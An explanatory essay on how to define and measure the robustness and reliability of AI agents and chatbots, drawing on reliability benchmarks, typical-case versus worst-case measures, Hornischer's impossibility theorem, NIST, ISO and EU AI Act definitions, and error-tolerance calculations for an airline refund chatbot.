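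Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study's first version, that an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they reject the forecast of perfect reliability in about three years that comes from extending the straight-line trend in their data. If they are right, going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and a chart of raw scores will look flat near the top even while progress continues at a steady rate.

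Evidence about why reliability sometimes improves would settle the dispute. Rabanser and colleagues think the gains in calibration and safety suggest that developers trained for them deliberately, which would support the separate-property view. But companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't rule out that these gains came with general capability. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with an added reward for consistency, and comparing their run shares at equal accuracy.

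### Whether the kinds of robustness go together

In absolute terms, a much better model usually does better at everything. The tracker's most accurate agent breaks fewer rules than its least accurate one and solves far more tasks, whether or not the instructions are paraphrased, so a buyer choosing between them wouldn't need separate tests.

Choosing between agents of similar accuracy is harder. The tracker's scores for consistency, paraphrase and safety roughly cover three of the four kinds of robustness, and they are barely correlated across its 15 agents.

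| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency and robustness to paraphrase | −0.15 |
| Outcome consistency and safety | 0.03 |
| Robustness to paraphrase and safety | 0.10 |

With only 15 agents, these figures are imprecise, and a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. The least accurate agent also strongly affects them because it fails consistently and breaks many rules. Without it, the correlation between outcome consistency and safety rises to 0.49. The safety score is also a poor measure of catastrophic failures, which are too rare to appear reliably in a few hundred tasks.

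Even one kind of robustness can vary between tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on *τ-bench*, which tests customer service. An airline that saw only the GAIA score might reject an agent that is fairly consistent at that work.

There is least evidence about unfamiliar and rare inputs. The Princeton study changes the format of data and the names of tools but doesn't test whether agents know less about obscure subjects. *ReliabilityBench* measures repeated runs, altered tasks and broken infrastructure together, but not rare knowledge or catastrophic harm. Humanity's First Exam combines repeated runs and variants of a question in a single score, so it can't show whether models that do well on one also do well on the other.

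A study that put the same agents through all four kinds of test would also need about 29 agents, roughly twice as many as Princeton tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

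## Whether the typical case or the worst case should set the standard

Suppose a chatbot handles 999,999 refund requests well and wipes the booking database during the next one. Someone judging it by its typical behaviour would call it extremely robust, while someone judging it by its worst would call it unusable. They already agree about what happened, so more testing wouldn't settle their disagreement.

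### The case for the typical

In *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, Yu, Khan and Xu (2022) argue that robustness should describe typical behaviour. They imagine a system whose accuracy barely varies over a million test cases but which fails dramatically in one. A worst-case measure can rank this system as less robust than one whose accuracy varies a lot, and they think the ranking should be reversed. They accept that the worst case matters in fields such as astronautics, but want measures for language systems to ignore atypical behaviour.

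Their simplest measure is the variance of a system's scores, $\sigma^2$, where a lower variance means more robustness. The same spread matters more when the average score, $\mu$, is low, so they also use the coefficient of variation, $\sigma/\mu$.

Yu and colleagues tried this on five systems that translate English into French. Four were each trained on one domain (news, biomedical texts, TED talks or Reddit posts), and the fifth, Apertium, uses hand-written rules. Each system translated sentences from all four domains. The researchers scored every sentence with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words match a human translation. To simulate an unforeseen domain, they left out one test set at a time and recalculated the coefficient. If it hardly changes whichever set is left out, it may also hold for an untested domain.

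| System | Mean BLEU | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Coefficient with one set left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 32.5 | 724 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Biomedical | 15.4 | 331 | 1.18 | 1.14–1.23 |
| TED talks | 10.4 | 206 | 1.39 | 1.30–1.50 |
| Reddit | 7.0 | 173 | 1.89 | 1.80–2.02 |
| Apertium | 1.8 | 49 | 3.83 | 3.56–3.98 |

The coefficient ranks the systems in the same order whichever set is missing, as Yu and colleagues hoped. But the variance ranks them in the opposite order, with Apertium as the most robust system, because its scores are nearly all close to zero and can't vary much. The coefficient's order also matches that of the mean scores, so this experiment gives no evidence that the coefficient measures anything beyond accuracy. The scores vary between sentences rather than between domains, so a system that did equally well in all four domains could still have a large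 variance.

A second experiment does compare domains. Four classifiers labeled product reviews as positive or negative for 21 kinds of product they hadn't trained on. The classifier trained on kitchen goods varied least across these products, but it averaged only 59% accuracy, against about 64% for the others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently terrible system counts as robust under their definition.

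They also asked people to type sentences into two anonymous translation systems and decide which was more consistent. The coefficient of variation matched their judgments on five of the six pairs, and mean BLEU would have matched them on the same five.

Their third measure starts from Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem about any set of scores with variance $\sigma^2$. At most a share $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ of the scores can lie $\epsilon$ or more away from the average. Yu and colleagues calculate how much of this allowance a system uses up:

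$$\gamma=\Pr\big(|X-\mu|\ge\epsilon\big)\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

A $\gamma$ near 0 means that large deviations are much rarer than the theorem allows, and a $\gamma$ of 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a chatbot scores 95% on 999 topics and zero on one. If $\epsilon$ is 10 points, $\gamma$ is about 0.01 and the chatbot looks extremely robust, but if $\epsilon$ is 90 points, $\gamma$ is about 0.9 and it looks fragile. So even with a measure designed for typical behaviour, the tester still has to decide how bad a failure must be to count.

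### When rare failures do most of the harm

A rare failure can do more harm than all the common ones together. Suppose an airline's language model makes an ordinary mistake in five of every 100 conversations, costing $2 of staff time each, and exposes passenger records in one of every 100,000, costing $50,000. The ordinary mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per conversation, and the exposed records cost 50 cents. A test of 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing the records failure, which accounts for five-sixths of the total cost.

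Ignoring atypical behaviour is more reasonable when there is a limit to how much harm a failure can do. The worst of a million translated Reddit posts probably does little more harm than an ordinary bad translation. The choice of standard depends on whether the harm from failures rises faster than their frequency falls. This can happen with an airline chatbot that has access to the booking database, but it can hardly happen with one that only explains baggage sizes.

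### A standard that no useful model can meet

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that demanding stability under every small change is self-defeating, even though it might seem the safest standard.

Take a behaviour $\varphi$, such as granting a refund. A model shows $\varphi$ robustly on an input if it also shows $\varphi$ on every relevantly similar input. The strict standard is that a behaviour is trustworthy only if the model shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all. If $s\sim s'$ means that two inputs are relevantly similar, a trustworthy $\varphi$ must satisfy

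$$\text{if } s\sim s' \text{ and the model shows } \varphi \text{ on } s, \text{ then it shows } \varphi \text{ on } s'.$$

Hornischer proved that if a chain of small changes connects any input to any other, the model must show each trustworthy behaviour on every input or on none.

A chain of refund requests shows why. The customer has an uninsured economy ticket, which the airline refunds only within 24 hours of booking, and asks for a refund with one of these explanations:

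1. "I booked it just now."
2. "I booked it a moment ago."
3. "I booked it a little while ago."
4. "I booked it a while ago."
5. "I booked it quite a while ago."
6. "I booked it a long while ago."
7. "I booked it ages ago."

Each explanation means nearly the same as the next, but the first customer should get a refund and the last shouldn't. Suppose the chatbot grants the first request and is trustworthy in doing so. The second request is relevantly similar, so the chatbot must grant it too. The same reasoning applies to each later request, up to the seventh. A chatbot that refuses the seventh must therefore have given different answers to two consecutive requests that mean nearly the same thing, which violates the standard.

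The airline could have the chatbot ask customers exactly when they booked if their request is vague. The theorem still applies, because there is still a first request at which the chatbot stops granting refunds and starts asking. But an unnecessary question takes the customer only a few seconds, while a wrong refusal might cost them the price of a ticket.

The theorem is less of a problem for bans. "Never cancels a booking without the customer's confirmation" describes something the chatbot should do on every input, which is compatible with the theorem. So an airline can, without contradiction, demand perfect stability for things that must never happen, but it can demand the same for verdicts that have to change with the facts only if it is careful about which requests count as similar.

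### If meaning has sharp boundaries

Hornischer notes that for a language model, "relevantly similar" could mean synonymous. If it means exactly synonymous, the premise that a chain connects every input to every other is false, because all the requests in a chain of exact synonyms have the same meaning. The inputs fall into separate clusters, and the theorem requires only that the model behave the same way throughout each cluster. The husband and wife who ask about the same ticket would get the same answer, and a customer with a different ticket could get a different one, as the airline wants.

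Meaning has such boundaries for some requests but not for others. The refund rule has a sharp boundary at 24 hours. A message that gives the exact time of booking falls on one side of it, but a message that says "a while ago" could fall on either. Even for exact times, carelessly chosen edits can join the clusters again, since a one-character typo turns "23 hours ago" into "25 hours ago".

Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption about chains and uses four principles instead:

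- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. For example, the chatbot should firmly refuse a refund for a flight that the passenger took last year.
- If granting refunds is trustworthy, so is the property of not being easy to trick into granting them. A chatbot has this property on a request if it either grants the request or also refuses every similar one.

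Together, the principles imply that no trustworthy behaviour has a boundary. Suppose one did, so that the chatbot refuses one request but grants a similar one. The chatbot is then easy to trick on the request it refuses. By the fourth principle, not being easy to trick is trustworthy, so by the third, there must be a request on which this property is robustly absent, meaning that the chatbot is easy to trick on that request and every similar one. It would then refuse all of these requests, but being easy to trick on the first also means granting at least one similar request, which is a contradiction.

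The fourth principle is the least obvious, and someone who wants to keep strict robustness might reject it. Hornischer defends it by arguing that we shouldn't trust a model's refusals if a tiny change could turn them into approvals. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

### Three ways to define the range

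Hornischer considers three definitions of robustness and what each one costs.

The first definition fixes a range $\epsilon$ in advance and requires the model's behaviour to stay the same within that distance of every input. All four principles hold under this definition, so no trustworthy behaviour can have a boundary within a cluster. This is harmless if the classes are well separated, but in many tasks some nearby inputs need different answers. Hornischer concludes that the definition is too strong.

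The second definition lets the range vary, so each input needs only some range, however small. This allows boundaries but gives up the third principle. However, the definition is too weak. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture a stop sign when its score exceeds 0.9. Typical networks are continuous functions, so if a picture scores 0.9001, a small enough change to the pixels will leave the score above 0.9. Every such classifier therefore counts as robust in recognising stop signs, however badly it was trained. The definition is even weaker for text if the distance between different messages can't be arbitrarily small, because the range can then shrink until it contains only the original message.

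The third definition uses probability. Let $P_s$ be a way of drawing inputs at random that favours those similar to $s$. The model shows $\varphi$ robustly on $s$ if

$$P_s\big(\{s' : \text{the model shows } \varphi \text{ on } s'\}\big)>\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.7. The definition also works for repeated runs of the same prompt. Hornischer's example is a model that mentions Paris when someone asks for a fact about the city. It does so robustly if most of its sampled replies would mention Paris.

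Suppose the chatbot grants a refund for the first four requests in the chain and refuses the last three. Suppose also that a random rewording has a 50% chance of leaving a request in place and a 25% chance of moving it one step in each direction. A rewording of the fourth request then has a 75% chance of being granted, and a rewording of the fifth has a 75% chance of being refused. With a threshold of 0.7, both answers are robust, even though two customers who say nearly the same thing get opposite answers. With a threshold of 0.8, neither is robust. The definition allows a boundary between refunds and refusals, but someone has to choose how many failures near it are acceptable.

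The probabilistic definition has other drawbacks. A behaviour can be robust on an input without occurring there, because the definition requires only a high probability. Two behaviours can also each pass the threshold while their combination fails it. If 75% of replies give the right verdict and 75% give the right deadline, as few as half may give both. Hornischer considers this definition the most promising of the three but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

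### What the official definitions leave open

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions of robustness and reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary for trustworthiness. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST adds that a robust system should limit harm to people when it is used in an unexpected setting, so the framework covers bad cases as well as ordinary ones.

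Another ISO/IEC standard, the 2022 vocabulary 22989, defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance under "any" circumstances. Read literally, this is a worst-case requirement that no system could meet. The vocabulary's definition of reliability is less strict than NIST's, since it requires consistent intended behaviour and results but doesn't rule out failure.

The ISO/IEC 24029 standards on testing neural networks include methods for both the worst case and the typical case. Part 2 covers formal methods for proving robustness properties, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. A proof covers every input in its domain, including the worst. Part 3, which ISO (2025) circulated as a draft, covers statistical methods for estimating how often a network fails.

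The European Union's AI Act uses flexible wording that avoids a choice between the typical case and the worst case. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backups or fail-safe plans may help. The article treats inputs designed to cause mistakes as a cybersecurity matter. Companies must declare their systems' accuracy and how they measured it, but the article doesn't require them to do the same for robustness.

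The definition by target, modifier, domain and tolerance shows how much remains to be filled in.

| Text | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, robustness | Level of performance | Circumstances | "A variety", not listed | None given |
| NIST framework, reliability | Performing as required | Time and conditions of use | Whatever the user specifies | No failure |
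| ISO/IEC 22989, robustness | Level of performance | Circumstances | All of them | None given |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and resilience | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from contact with people | Those that may occur | "Appropriate" and "as possible" |

Each of the robustness definitions can be read in a way that lets an airline comply by testing only its model's average accuracy. None of them specifies whether to test rewordings, repeated runs or rare fares, or how many failures to accept. The reliability definition is stricter, but "as required" could still mean 95% accuracy.

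### The European standards

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary refund chatbot probably wouldn't be covered. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the amendment.

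Those standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the ten areas for which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements unless they show otherwise.

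By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published the standard on quality management and were still developing those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Work on robustness was further behind. In May 2025, the German standards body DIN listed its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a project, with accuracy and robustness in a single part. DIN now lists a separate part for each and gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both, just under 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

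CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft AI standard to skip the formal vote if its consultation goes well. Any comments then have to wait for the next version. A vague tolerance in the first robustness standard could therefore be published even if reviewers noticed it.

### Setting a tolerance for the refund chatbot

An airline doesn't have to wait for a standard to decide how many errors it can accept. It can start from the harm that reaches customers and work backwards. Suppose the chatbot drafts a wrong reply with probability $p$, and a member of staff catches a share $c$ of the wrong drafts before they go out. Customers then receive wrong replies at a rate of $p(1-c)$. To keep this rate below a limit $r$, the airline needs

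$$p\le\frac{r}{1-c}.$$

The table is based on a limit of one wrong reply in 1,000. The last column shows how many independent test conversations, all without a failure, would be needed to support the required error rate under the rule of three.

| Share of errors that staff catch | Acceptable error rate for the chatbot | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
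| 99% | 1 in 10 | 30 |

Typical behaviour is therefore a sensible main standard when a person checks every reply. The airline mostly needs to know how much time the chatbot saves, which depends on its average accuracy. It also helps to know how accuracy varies between topics, because this shows where staff will have to make the most corrections. But the airline should measure $c$ separately for each kind of error. Staff may spot a wrong baggage allowance at once but miss an invented bereavement rule, because they seldom deal with those fares either. They also have to check each reply before the chatbot acts on it, because finding a wrongly cancelled booking afterwards doesn't restore the seat.

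When nobody checks the chatbot's output, the airline needs different standards for actions and answers. It should judge unrequested cancellations by the worst case and have the booking software block them. For refund verdicts, it should set a maximum error rate for each kind of request, so that a high error rate on rare fares isn't hidden by good results on common ones. If a customer's wording leaves the right answer unclear, the chatbot should ask for the booking date or look it up. If the airline can't run 3,000 test conversations about bereavement fares, it should send customers who ask about them to a person.
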